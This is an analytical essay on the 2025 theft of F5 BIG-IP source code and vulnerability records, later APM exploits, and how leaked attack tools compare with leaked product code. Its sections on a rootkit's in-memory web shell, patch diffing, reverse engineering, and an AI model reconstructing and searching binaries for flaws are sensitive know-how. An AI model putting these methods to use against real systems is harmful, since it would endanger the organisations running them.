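A BIG-IP device sits between the internet and an organisation's servers. It shares incoming requests among the servers, manages traffic and blocks some attacks, as SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) explains. An optional component, Access Policy Manager (APM), checks who is connecting and gives remote staff access to the internal network. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* says government agencies and Fortune 500 companies rely on BIG-IP, and counts more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP devices that are exposed to the internet.

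The device has to accept traffic from unknown users, so an attacker can reach it without first breaking into anything else. *Confirmed compromise of F5 network*, an alert from the UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, warns that an attacker who controls the device may be able to read the passwords and keys stored on it, move further into the network and stay there. Attackers knew this before the theft. Apostol (2024), in *Threat Actor ‘Velvet Ant’ Exploits F5 Load Balancers for Persistence*, describes a spying campaign, discovered in late 2023, in which a group kept its access to a large organisation by running its operation through the victim's old BIG-IP devices.

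### What the intruders took

F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025. On 12 September the US Justice Department decided that F5 should delay telling the public, and the company disclosed the theft on 15 October, according to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the US financial regulator. By then F5 had established that the intruders had been in its systems for a long time, and later reports put this at 12 months or more. F5 blamed a state without naming it. Later reports attributed the theft to UNC5221, a spying group based in China, though The Hacker News (2025) notes that Mandiant, the Google-owned company that tracks the group, declined to comment.

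F5 released its quarterly security update the day it disclosed the theft. The update fixed 44 flaws, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The US and UK governments told organisations to install it, and CISA called the thief an "imminent threat to federal networks", according to The Stack. For 67 days after F5 detected the breach, customers did not know that an attacker might have a list of flaws in their equipment. An earlier announcement would have let them watch their devices more closely, but it could also have prompted other attackers to look for flaws that F5 had not yet fixed.

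The intruders had access to the system where F5 develops BIG-IP and to an internal library of engineering knowledge. The filing lists the stolen source code separately from the information about flaws F5 was still working on. Some files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their devices.

| What the thief took | What an attacker can do with it | When it loses its value |
|---|---|---|
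| Parts of BIG-IP's source code | Search for flaws that nobody knows about | As F5 fixes flaws and changes the code |
| Records of flaws F5 was fixing | Start writing exploits without a search | When customers install the patches |
| Some customers' configurations | Choose targets and adapt an attack to them | When those customers change their configuration |

Michael Sikorski of Unit 42 told The Hacker News that the records made this theft more urgent than a theft of code alone, since finding usable flaws in stolen code takes time. A record of a flaw can show which component is faulty and what sort of traffic triggers the fault. The maker's engineers have also confirmed the flaw, so an attacker wastes no time on false alarms like those in the audit of the Windows 2000 code.

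F5 counted 24,000 downloads of the patched versions in the first week and made more than 200 custom releases for particular customers. One download can serve many devices, so the count doesn't show how many devices were updated. F5's security chief said the updates dealt with the high-severity flaws described in the stolen information. He didn't say whether they covered the less severe ones, and F5's severity ratings soon turned out to be unreliable.

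### A flaw with the wrong rating

The flaws F5 patched on 15 October included CVE-2025-53521, in APM. According to the first public description, preserved in Rapid7's *F5 Networks* (2025), certain traffic could shut down the program that handles the device's traffic. In such an attack, called a denial of service, the device stops working but the attacker gains no control over it. F5 rated its severity 7.5 out of 10.

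In March 2026 F5 learned that an attacker had used the flaw to run programs on the device, according to CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager*. The attacker didn't need a password. F5 raised the severity rating to 9.8 on 27 March, and CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue the same day, giving federal agencies three days to deal with it.

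Random data sent to a program with a buffer overflow like the one in Internet Explorer 5 will usually just crash it, but carefully chosen data can give the attacker control. At the end of March, a notice from NCSC Ireland still classed the F5 flaw as a failure to limit resource use. The GCVE record now classes it as a stack-based buffer overflow.

The low rating probably left customers exposed for longer. Benjamin Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, told CSO that a denial-of-service flaw had not looked urgent and that many administrators had probably given it low priority. The October patch worked, so anyone who installed it promptly may have escaped. CybelAngel's *PoisonedRefresh is the F5 Rootkit Your File Scanner Won’t Find* reports that 795 APM devices on the internet were still vulnerable on 7 September 2026, almost 11 months after the patch.

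The episode also weakens F5's assurance in October that it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or allowed remote code execution. That assurance rested on F5's own judgment of how serious its flaws were, which a thief with the records had good reason to check.

### Whether the theft led to the attacks

Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) says that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data" to develop exploits. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, calls the flaw "highly likely" to be linked to the theft and names UNC5221 as the suspected attacker. Neither gives evidence beyond the theft and the order of events. Miller-Osborn's employer, Dataminr, gains from a dramatic story because it sells early warnings, and her article advertises that the company's AI had flagged the flaw in October. F5 doesn't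 appear to have connected the attacks with the theft.

The claim assumes that CVE-2025-53521 was in the stolen records, which F5 doesn't seem to have confirmed. It may well have been, because F5 rated the flaw high in October, and the security chief said the update covered the high-severity flaws the thief had seen.

The date of the first attack would be the most useful evidence:

| First attack through the flaw | What it would suggest |
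|---|---|
| Before the thief could read F5's records | The theft did not cause it |
| After that, but before 15 October 2025 | The attacker did not work from the patch, and the theft is a strong suspect |
| After 15 October 2025 | The attacker could have used the stolen records, the patch or neither |

F5's advisory gives only the month when the company learned of the exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) points out that attackers may therefore have taken over some devices before their owners installed the patch. F5 described a case in which an intruder had tampered with a device's integrity checker, which looks for altered system files, before the customer upgraded to another version. F5 didn't date the upgrade, but if it was the October one and the customer installed it promptly, the attack must have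 happened before the disclosure or very soon after it.

The malware makes it harder to tell when a device was attacked. Sophos' *Dissecting a PHP web server rootkit* analyses a program from this campaign that infects the device's web server. When the server opens one of three BIG-IP script files, the malware adds a hidden web shell to the copy in memory and leaves the file on disk unchanged. The web shell runs whatever commands the intruder sends. A related installer looks for BIG-IP upgrade files so that the infection can survive an upgrade. A device that an attacker took over in September 2025 could therefore have stayed infected after its owner installed the October patch, and investigators who found the infection in March might not be able to tell when the attack happened.

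Whoever wrote this malware knew BIG-IP well, but this is weak evidence that they had its source code, because anyone with full access to a device can see the names of the script files and the layout of the upgrade files. Sophos said it didn't have enough evidence to name an attacker. The security company ESET, which named the malware PoisonedRefresh, had said in April that it was undecided (see Expert Insights' *F5 BIG-IP Web Shell Runs in Memory, Evading File Scans* (2026)).

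The security company Resecurity claimed more broadly that UNC5221 was attacking BIG-IP devices after the theft. RH-ISAC's *F5 BIG-IP Source Code Leak Tied to UNC5221 Utilizing BRICKSTORM Backdoor* summarises Resecurity's report, which describes a toolkit built around a program called BRICKSTORM. PoisonedRefresh appears to be a different program, which removes the simplest way to connect the two sets of attacks. UNC5221 could still be behind both, since a group can have more than one tool.

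Other attackers could have worked from the patch by comparing the October version of BIG-IP with the previous one, looking for changes in how APM handles traffic, and trying to trigger the old behaviour. The advisory specified which configuration was vulnerable. They would still have had to pick the right change out of an update that fixed dozens of flaws, and then notice that a flaw thought to cause only a crash could give them control. That is well within the ability of a top-tier attacker, and they had about five months to do it.

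By 30 March there was still no public exploit, according to Beazley Security. This is slight evidence that the attacker had inside information, because if the patch had made the flaw's true severity easy to see, one might have expected some researcher to publish it during those months. But the denial-of-service label gave researchers, as well as administrators, less reason to look.

Even if the thief was behind the attacks, it would be hard to tell which part of the stolen material made them possible. F5's record of the flaw presumably described a crash, since that is what F5 told the public. Someone then had to discover that the flaw could do more, which F5's engineers had missed even though they had the source code. The thief may have used the record to find the flaw and the code to work out what else it could do.

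F5 could test whether the theft and the attacks were linked without knowing who the attacker was. It knows which customers' configurations were in the stolen files, and it must know some of the victims. The flaw affects only devices with a certain APM configuration, so the stolen files could have helped the thief choose targets. If customers in those files were victims much more often than other APM users, it would be hard to dismiss the theft as a factor. A lack of overlap would prove little, because anyone can find APM devices by scanning the internet. ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reports one such scan.

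The theft seems a plausible cause, but the present evidence does not prove it. The thief probably had a description of the flaw before the public did, and had the skill and motive to use it. That is a stronger case than anyone has made for the Windows XP leak, but a weaker one than for the 2004 bitmap attack, where the person who published the flaw said it came from the leaked code.

### The zero-day of September 2026

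On 22 September 2026 F5 patched another critical flaw in APM, CVE-2026-94127, which attackers were already exploiting. CISA added it to its catalogue the same day, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-94127* (2026). The flaw is also a buffer overflow, and it affects devices that issue OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on a person's behalf without knowing the password. Constantin (2026) reports in *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* that more than 15,000 APM systems were on the internet at the time, though only those that issue such tokens were vulnerable.

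This flaw is a better test of how useful the stolen source code was. F5 had said in October 2025 that it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws, and it found this one internally, according to Security NEXT's *「BIG-IP APM」に脆弱性、悪用を確認* (2026). The flaw therefore probably wasn't in the stolen records, unless F5 had again recorded a serious flaw as a minor one. If the theft helped the attackers, it was probably because they had read the code, though nobody seems to have claimed that they had.

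F5 issued fixes for three series of BIG-IP versions, two of which were already in use when it disclosed the theft. The mistake may therefore have been in the code the thief copied, although a later update could have introduced it. Attackers could also have found it by examining the binary, which AI models had made easier by the autumn of 2026.

CISA thus listed at least two exploited BIG-IP flaws within a year of the disclosure. That alone doesn't point to the theft, because attackers had exploited BIG-IP on a large scale before. Miller-Osborn mentions one such flaw from 2021 and another from 2022. Even if new entries normally averaged one a year, chance alone would produce two or more in about one year out of four. Knowing whether the stolen files included the faulty code behind CVE-2026-94127 would be more informative. F5 is best placed to check, but it doesn't appear to have said whether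 they did.

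## Leaked attack tools compared with leaked product code

F5's records of unfixed flaws could have saved the thief the work of searching for them. A leaked attack tool saves far more work, and after several such leaks, attacks rose so sharply that the increase was obvious without statistics. If leaked product code helped attackers as much, its effects should be about as easy to see.

### Hacking Team's Flash exploits

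The 2015 leak at Hacking Team exposed exploits for flaws that software makers didn't yet know about. The most useful ones attacked Flash Player, Adobe's program for showing video and games in a browser. Criminals added them to exploit kits, which are software packages that attack the computers of people who visit a malicious web page.

*Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015) charts how often the security company F-Secure detected Flash exploits in the month of the leak. Zeus News (2015) reproduces a researcher's dated notes on when exploit kits began using a second flaw from the leak.

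| July 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Hacking Team's files become public |
| 6 | Detections of Flash exploits start to rise |
| 8 | Adobe patches the first Flash flaw |
| About 10 | Detections start to fall |
| 11 | The Angler kit uses the second flaw, and detections rise again |
| 13 | The Neutrino kit uses it too, still before a patch |

By 13 July at least six kits had used the first flaw. Few causes other than the leak could produce this pattern, so the lack of a comparison product matters little.

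The criminals still had some work to do, because the leaked exploit only opened the computer's calculator as a demonstration, according to Vulners. But it came with an extensive guide, which Malwarebytes thought might explain why this was one of the fastest cases on record (Security Affairs).

At least one attacker seems to have had the exploit before the leak, since Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* links it to attacks in Korea and Japan on 1 July. The leak gave it to many more. In *The Italian Connection*, Moran and Koehl (2015) found that several independent espionage groups, which they believed to be in China, soon used the Flash exploits too, even though these groups had resources of their own.

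### The NSA's Windows exploits

On 14 April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a collection of the NSA's Windows exploits. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, counted eight vulnerabilities in it and thought the theft dated from 2012 or 2013. Three of the eight already had patches by then, and Microsoft fixed another in 2014 after attackers used it. Microsoft learned of the other four only in early 2017, from the NSA. Anyone could have looked for those four flaws in the Windows binaries for roughly four years, but nobody seems to have reported them.

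Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* summarises a Washington Post report that the NSA warned Microsoft because the agency had discovered the theft. Microsoft patched the four flaws on 14 March, a month before the exploits came out (Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017)), so Fortune (2017) called the release a dud.

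Many computers didn't have the patch. The collection also included DoublePulsar, a hidden program that lets an intruder keep control of a computer, and researchers scanned the internet for machines that had it. One company found 106,410 on Friday 21 April and 183,107 the following Monday, according to Silicon UK. CyberScoop reported another researcher's count of 30,000 to 50,000, while Check Point (2017) put the total at more than 400,000 by early May. The scans clearly didn't measure the same thing, but even the lowest figure is far above anything linked to leaked product code.

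On 12 May a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue, one of the leaked exploits, to spread ransomware. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reports that it hit 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. Loss estimates vary widely. The head of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Johnson that the first four days cost more than $1 billion. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* attributes the $4 billion estimate to one risk-modelling firm and says others expected hundreds of millions. The White House later blamed North Korea (The Washington Times, 2017).

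NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The drug company Merck reported losses of $300 million for one quarter and expected about as much in the next. The food company Mondelez lost about $150 million. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the total for companies that had reported losses at $1.2 billion, and thinks the real cost was much higher. The US and UK governments blamed Russia (Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*).

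The leak explains only part of NotPetya's damage. The attackers got in through hijacked updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and NotPetya spread using stolen passwords as well as the NSA's leaked exploits. WannaCry depended much more on the leak.

### Mirai, Babuk and Shai-Hulud

In the other three cases the source code of the tool itself became public. Mirai takes over cameras, routers and similar devices, mostly ones that still have their factory passwords, and uses them to flood websites with traffic. Its author released the code on 30 September 2016.

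*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* found 24 distinct Mirai programs uploaded to VirusTotal in the eight weeks before the code's release. The total reached 594 by the end of January, so new ones arrived about ten times as fast after that. Some of this increase probably came from researchers paying more attention, and one version of the code can produce several files because programmers have to compile it separately for each type of processor. But the paper also found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many different people were running Mirai.

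The number of infected devices grew much less. It was already between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November after one variant began using a flaw in home routers, and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February. The network company Level 3 reported 213,000 before the release and 493,000 after it (Pindrop), but these seem to be running totals. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices active each hour. The new operators were competing for the same badly protected devices, so they may have reached a limit like the one in the Zeus study.

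More Mirai operators still meant more attacks. In October 2016 one of them disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which made Twitter, Netflix and GitHub hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues saw no sign that this operator had improved the code. *How many Mirai variants are there?* (Liu and Wang, 2018) later sorted some 21,000 samples into 116 branches. Mirai's descendants are still active. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* describes one whose largest attack reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the peak that Antonakakis and colleagues recorded for the original Mirai.

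Attackers took longer to reuse Babuk, a ransomware program. A developer leaked its source code in September 2021, and SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* found few signs of its use before early 2022. Ten ransomware families based on the code appeared between mid-2022 and mid-2023, all of which attacked VMware ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one server.

One of the ten may have come from Conti, a large and well-organised gang. Leaked chats show that in early 2021 Conti was struggling to get its own ESXi ransomware to work. It had a version by April 2022, and SentinelOne thinks Babuk's code may have helped. If so, the leak helped experienced criminals as well as beginners. Many of the people using leaked ransomware code or kits were probably newcomers, since Cisco Talos found that they often demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while established gangs typically asked for millions.

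Analysts sometimes attribute too much ransomware to the leaked Babuk code. Cisco Talos lists ESXiArgs, which spread in February 2023, as derived from Babuk, but SentinelOne compared the two programs and found little in common. The leak also helped some victims, because researchers used the code to build a free decryption tool, released about two months later (SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*).

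Shai-Hulud is a worm that steals programmers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their software packages. TeamPCP, a group that had used the worm in the TanStack attack, released its source code on 12 May 2026. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code* reports that the group included instructions and promised money to people who used it. GitHub removed the repositories, but other users had already copied them. About a week later, the security company OX Security found four new malicious packages, one of which contained the worm's code (SecurityWeek). In August, a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 1,300 packages (TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*).

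It is hard to say how much of this the release caused. TeamPCP's own latest wave had started only the day before (Akamai), and ChainDrop could be the work of people who already had the code. The increase was also not steady. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one known version of the worm went unseen for 111 days before turning up in four package releases in September. Australian authorities had charged two alleged TeamPCP members in August (Waqas, 2026, *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*), which makes the effect of the release even harder to isolate. Shai-Hulud is good evidence that criminals copy a leaked tool quickly, but weaker evidence about how many extra attacks result.

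### From product code to a working attack

Someone who starts with leaked product code has to complete several steps before attacking anyone, and can fail at any of them. With other kinds of leaked material, some of those steps are already done.

| Step | How it can go wrong | Material in which it is already done |
|---|---|---|
| Find a mistake | Most of the 45 candidates in the audit of Windows 2000 came to nothing | Records of unfixed flaws, exploits |
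| Prove that an outsider can reach it | Six of those mistakes were in code that Microsoft never built into Windows 2000 | Most records of unfixed flaws, exploits |
| Find out whether it gives control or only causes a crash | F5 thought a critical flaw could only shut a program down | Exploits |
| Write an exploit that works reliably | Cutillas and Jacotot did not finish one for CS:GO | Exploits |
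| Add a program that does the damage | Conti had trouble with its ESXi ransomware | Complete tools such as WannaCry |

The chances of completing each step multiply. If one reader in five succeeds at each step, an invented figure, only about one in 3,000 would complete all five, but one in five would succeed if they started with a working exploit. Readers can improve these odds by sharing their work. After the 2004 Windows leak, for example, the anonymous poster's demonstration gave criminals something much closer to a leaked exploit than to leaked product code.

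Most of the table doesn't apply to attack tools that don't rely on a software flaw. The original Mirai needed only factory passwords, and Shai-Hulud uses stolen credentials. Babuk encrypts files but doesn't break into networks, so its users need another way in.

How close leaked material is to a working attack matters much more than whether it is source code or a binary. The NSA's exploits leaked mostly as binaries, and hackers began reverse-engineering and reusing them within days, according to CyberScoop. Attackers gained more from those binaries than anyone is known to have gained from millions of lines of leaked Windows source code.

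The contrast may be partly because leaked tools are easier to recognise. SentinelOne found Babuk's descendants by searching for an ungrammatical message in the original code. Exploits based on leaked product code carry no such mark, so a few could be missing from the record. But researchers would have noticed a new worm on the scale of WannaCry, wherever its exploit came from, and identified the flaw it used. The product-code leaks are therefore unlikely to have caused so large a rise in attacks, though they could have caused a much smaller one.

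### The objection that victims had not patched

Microsoft's patch was available for almost two months before WannaCry. Dan Tentler, the researcher who produced the lowest DoublePulsar count, said the outbreak was happening "because nobody patches" (Synopsys). On this view, WannaCry shows how badly organisations maintain their computers but gives little evidence about the danger of leaks.

Tentler was right that prompt patching would have prevented most of the damage, but the unpatched computers were there before the leak too. Russo argues that the March patch had in effect disclosed the flaw. Attackers then had a month to write an exploit, yet the mass infections began only after the Shadow Brokers published a finished one. A month is too short for this to be conclusive, but WannaCry's history is better evidence that the leak mattered. Symantec found that an almost identical version, which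 spread with stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue, had been in use since February and had infected only a few organisations.

The objection also fails for most of the other tools. Criminals used both Flash flaws before Adobe had patched them. A software update can't fix a factory password that the owner never changed, stop Babuk from encrypting files once an intruder is in control, or cancel a programmer's stolen token.

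Poor patching also can't explain why leaked tools did so much more harm than leaked product code. Attackers had plenty of vulnerable machines to target when the Windows XP code leaked, but that leak didn't include a finished exploit.

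## What the strongest attackers already know

The strongest attackers are best able to turn leaked source code into exploits, but they may learn the least from a leak. A state's hackers may have already read the code with the owner's permission, stolen a copy years earlier, or learned what they needed from the binary. If so, a public leak mainly helps weaker attackers catch up. The evidence for this is fairly good for Windows, but much weaker for code that runs only on its owner's servers.

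### Governments that could read Windows

Microsoft has shared some of its source code for decades, and says it first shared Windows code with academics in 1991. eWeek's *Getting at Windows Source* (2001) reported that about 1,000 large customers were eligible to read the Windows 2000 code. By October 2003, Microsoft (2003) counted more than 650,000 developers in its source-sharing schemes. These schemes covered many products, so the number of people who had seen the main Windows code was probably far smaller. But the products included Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, whose code leaked in 2004 and 2020.

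In January 2003, Microsoft (2003) announced a Government Security Program that would let governments review Windows code free of charge. The first to sign were NATO and Atlas, a Russian organisation acting for the country's government communications agency. Britain joined later that month. China followed in February through CNITSEC, a state body that tests and certifies security products, according to Microsoft (2003). Each government decides whether to reveal its membership, so some members may not be publicly known. The program now has more than 40 member countries and international organisations, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*.

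Microsoft chose member countries partly by their intellectual property laws and excluded those under a US trade embargo, such as Cuba and Iraq (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003). North Korea, which the White House blamed for WannaCry, is very unlikely to have been a member. Lawful access therefore can't explain what every top-tier attacker knows.

Members could read the code but not take it away. At first they used a review tool and could not alter, recompile or disclose anything, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). Later they could also visit secure centres, including one in Singapore where governments could examine the code with their own tools, as Siew (2016) reported in *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments*. Today members can also search the code of Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and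 SQL Server through a read-only website, and Microsoft lists looking for vulnerabilities as one of its uses. Microsoft can record which files a visitor opens, but it cannot tell what the visitor has noticed in them.

US diplomats suspected that China had misused this access. In a 2009 cable published by WikiLeaks, they wrote that TOPSEC, a Chinese security company, had received Windows code through CNITSEC's agreement and had employed a well-known hacker, Lin Yong. They saw a "strong possibility" that China was using such companies' talent for attacks, according to The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010). This evidence is weak because Lin Yong worked at TOPSEC from June 2002 to March 2003 and CNITSEC signed only on 28 February 2003, an overlap of about a month at most. The cable also doesn't seem to have identified any exploit based on the code. Microsoft replied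 that members read the code in a managed and audited environment.

Some Chinese companies also received information probably more useful than source code. Microsoft runs a scheme that gives security companies early details of flaws so they can prepare defences, and at least a dozen Chinese members used to get them 24 hours or more before the patch. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft accused one of them of a leak in 2012, and suspected at least two more of leaks before a mass attack on Exchange servers in 2021. In 2025, after attackers broke into more than 400 organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft investigated whether the scheme had leaked again, but it has not published an answer. It has stopped sending working demonstrations of flaws to members in countries that require companies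 to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get a general description when the patch comes out.

Microsoft also said that it had closed its code-review centres in China and that nobody had visited one since 2019. It doesn't appear to have said whether Chinese agencies can still read code online. If they can't, a leak of recent Windows code would be more useful to China than the leak of XP code was in 2020.

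### Copies stolen earlier

Russian intruders have had access to Microsoft's code at least twice. The first was during the SolarWinds campaign, in which they got into many organisations through a tampered update to network management software. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft's Tools to Fight Solorigate Attack Are Now Open Source* (2021) reports that Microsoft closed its investigation in February 2021 and found no evidence that they had reached its production services or customer data. The company said the intruders viewed only a few files in each of nearly all the repositories they opened. But they downloaded some of the code for Exchange, the Azure cloud service and Intune, which manages companies' devices.

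In January 2024 Microsoft discovered that the same group, which the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into its systems in November 2023 and stolen emails. The group used information from the emails to get into some of the company's source code repositories. Microsoft doesn't appear to have said which ones.

These thefts show that a state can get proprietary source code, but not that Russia has a full copy of any Microsoft product. Microsoft said the SolarWinds intruders' search terms suggested that they were looking for secrets such as passwords. That fits the view that secrets stored beside code matter more than the code itself. Microsoft blamed a Chinese group for the mass attack on Exchange soon afterwards, so that attack is not good evidence that the stolen code was useful.

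A stolen copy also goes out of date. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured how quickly programmers rewrote Firefox, whose old versions are all public. The share of lines that had changed after n new versions roughly followed this formula:

share changed = A × (1 − e^(−rn))

Here A is the share of lines that programmers will ever change, and r is how quickly they change them. For Firefox's C++ code, the largest part of the program, A was about 78% and r about 0.037. After ten versions, or a little over a year at Firefox's pace, about 24% of the lines would have changed. About a fifth would probably never change.

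If closed products change at a similar rate, a state with a year-old copy can still read about three quarters of the current code. A new leak would give it the rest, where testers expect most of the bugs. The XP code was 18 years old when it became public, so it probably contained little new to a state with an earlier copy. But closed products may change more slowly than Firefox, which issued a new version about every six weeks.

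States still steal source code, including F5's. They would have less reason to take the risk if they could learn everything from binaries. They may want the secrets and records of flaws more than the code itself, but these thefts at least suggest that they don't already have everything they want.

### What reverse engineering recovers

An attacker with neither permission to read the source code nor a stolen copy of it can still study the binary. A disassembler starts where the program starts and follows each jump and call, which separates the instructions from the data and shows where each function begins and ends. A decompiler then works out which values belong to the same variable and turns comparisons and jumps back into conditions and loops.

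Suppose a programmer wrote this check on incoming data:

`if (packet->name_length > MAX_NAME) return ERR_TOO_LONG;`

A decompiler might produce:

`if (64 < *(uint *)(a1 + 8)) return -5;`

The logic has survived, but the analyst has to work out that "a1" is a network packet and that the number stored eight bytes into it is the length of a name. They usually do this by following outside data from where it enters the program, renaming things as they go. If the programmer had forgotten the check, it would be missing from both versions.

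The analyst can't recover comments, the history of changes, or features that the compiler left out from a binary. The comment in the Windows 2000 code about a deleted length check showed readers exactly where to look. In the binary, they would see only that the function has no check, which is also true of many functions that don't need one. But the binary does show exactly how the compiler arranged memory and whether it removed a check as unnecessary, which an exploit developer needs to know even with the source code.

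Debugging names, patch comparison and fuzzing can all make a binary easier to study, but nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much work it takes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the US research organisation RAND Corporation, provides some of the closest evidence. RAND obtained data on 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Of these, 123 used flaws in closed-source products. The group developed more than 70% of the 207 exploits in a month or less, not counting the time it spent finding the flaws. It's unclear whether the group had source code for any of the closed-source products.

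If source code makes flaws three to five times easier to find, as in the estimate Anderson quoted, a state without the code can make up the difference by hiring more specialists. A criminal working alone may give up or choose another target.

### How often two groups find the same flaw

An attacker who can find flaws in a product may not have found the ones a leak would reveal. If skilled groups usually find the same flaws, a state that has studied the product for years will already know most of what readers of the leaked code could discover. But if groups usually find different flaws, even that state could learn of new ones from the leak.

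RAND measured how often outsiders found and disclosed flaws that the private group was keeping secret. It treated the group as a stand-in for a state. Outsiders disclosed less than 1% of the flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, although a quarter became public within about 18 months.

Other people found higher rates. Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells zero-days, thought the average life was closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 serious flaws in open-source software and counted those that at least two different parties had reported:

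| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | Not broken out here | 14% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| All, including the encryption library OpenSSL | Over 2,600 | 12.7% |

In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes in the first version of their paper, which had given higher figures. Many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice. The first version had also suggested that flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. They withdrew this claim because nobody outside government knows what sort of flaws the NSA keeps. The table shows the corrected figures.

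Herr and colleagues still thought RAND's rate was too low. RAND had usable dates for only about 127 flaws, and nobody else could check its data. Their own count also has gaps. People rarely report a flaw once a patch is public, and attackers don't report flaws at all, so the true rate could be higher. But the flaws a state keeps may be harder to find than average. In figures from Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, researchers reported 17% of the most severe flaws more than once, compared with 28% of flaws one level down.

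The two studies may disagree less than their headline figures suggest. If a flaw has the same chance of becoming public every year, an average life of 6.9 years implies a chance of about 13% a year, not RAND's 5.7%. One reason for the difference is that RAND's rate includes flaws the group found during the year, which outsiders had less time to rediscover. Another may be that the average life includes flaws the group disclosed itself.

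The best evidence about what states already know would come from comparing two secret collections. Ablon says this would have been ideal, but neither study did it. Still, all these rates suggest that most flaws have only one known finder for a year or more, so a state probably doesn't know most of the flaws that new readers of leaked code would find.

A state may not need the flaws it could find in leaked code. Ablon advised groups that attack systems to keep a few flaws in reserve for each software package. A state that already has three ways into a product gains little from a fourth, except as a replacement when the maker patches one, though a state with none could gain a great deal. The claim that top-tier attackers learn nothing new from a leak is therefore too strong, but it's reasonable to think that many of them learn little they need.

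### How AI changes the value of source code

AI models are reducing the advantage of having a program's source code over having only its binary. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its model on closed-source programs. The researchers gave the model a stripped binary, from which the maker had removed any names left over from the source code, and had it reconstruct plausible source code. They then gave it both the binary and the reconstructed code, asked it to find vulnerabilities, and told it to check its findings against the original binary. They ran this search many times on each program.

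The model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some let an attacker shut down servers remotely, and others gave full control of smartphones through their firmware. It also wrote exploits that combined several flaws to gain higher privileges on desktop computers. None of these flaws had a patch at the time, so Anthropic published no details. Anthropic also gave no success rate or cost for the closed-source work. For comparison, a thousand searches of OpenBSD's source code cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

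An attacker needs to reconstruct the code only once for each version of a program and can reuse it in hundreds of searches, so even an expensive reconstruction may add little to the cost of finding each flaw. But mistakes in the reconstructed code could cause false alarms or hide real flaws, so checking against the binary matters.

Carlini and colleagues also warn that defences that work mainly by making attacks tedious may become much weaker against attackers who use AI. They were writing about protections built into programs, but the same reasoning applies to keeping a shipped program's source code secret.

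The change may be uneven. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the model raised false alarms. They also expected it to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' programs. If they were right, leaked source code would still help attackers more with those products than with a browser. But Schneier and Lie thought an attacker who knew such a field well could make up for the model's weakness.

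No published study seems to have compared how well a model finds flaws with and without the source code. The exploit tests in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) don't make this comparison. One of them, ExploitGym, gives the model the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the binary for each of 898 patched flaws. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours each, compared with 15 for an earlier Anthropic model. This shows how quickly models are getting better at turning known flaws into exploits, but not how much the source code helped. Researchers could find out by repeating the tests with only the binaries.

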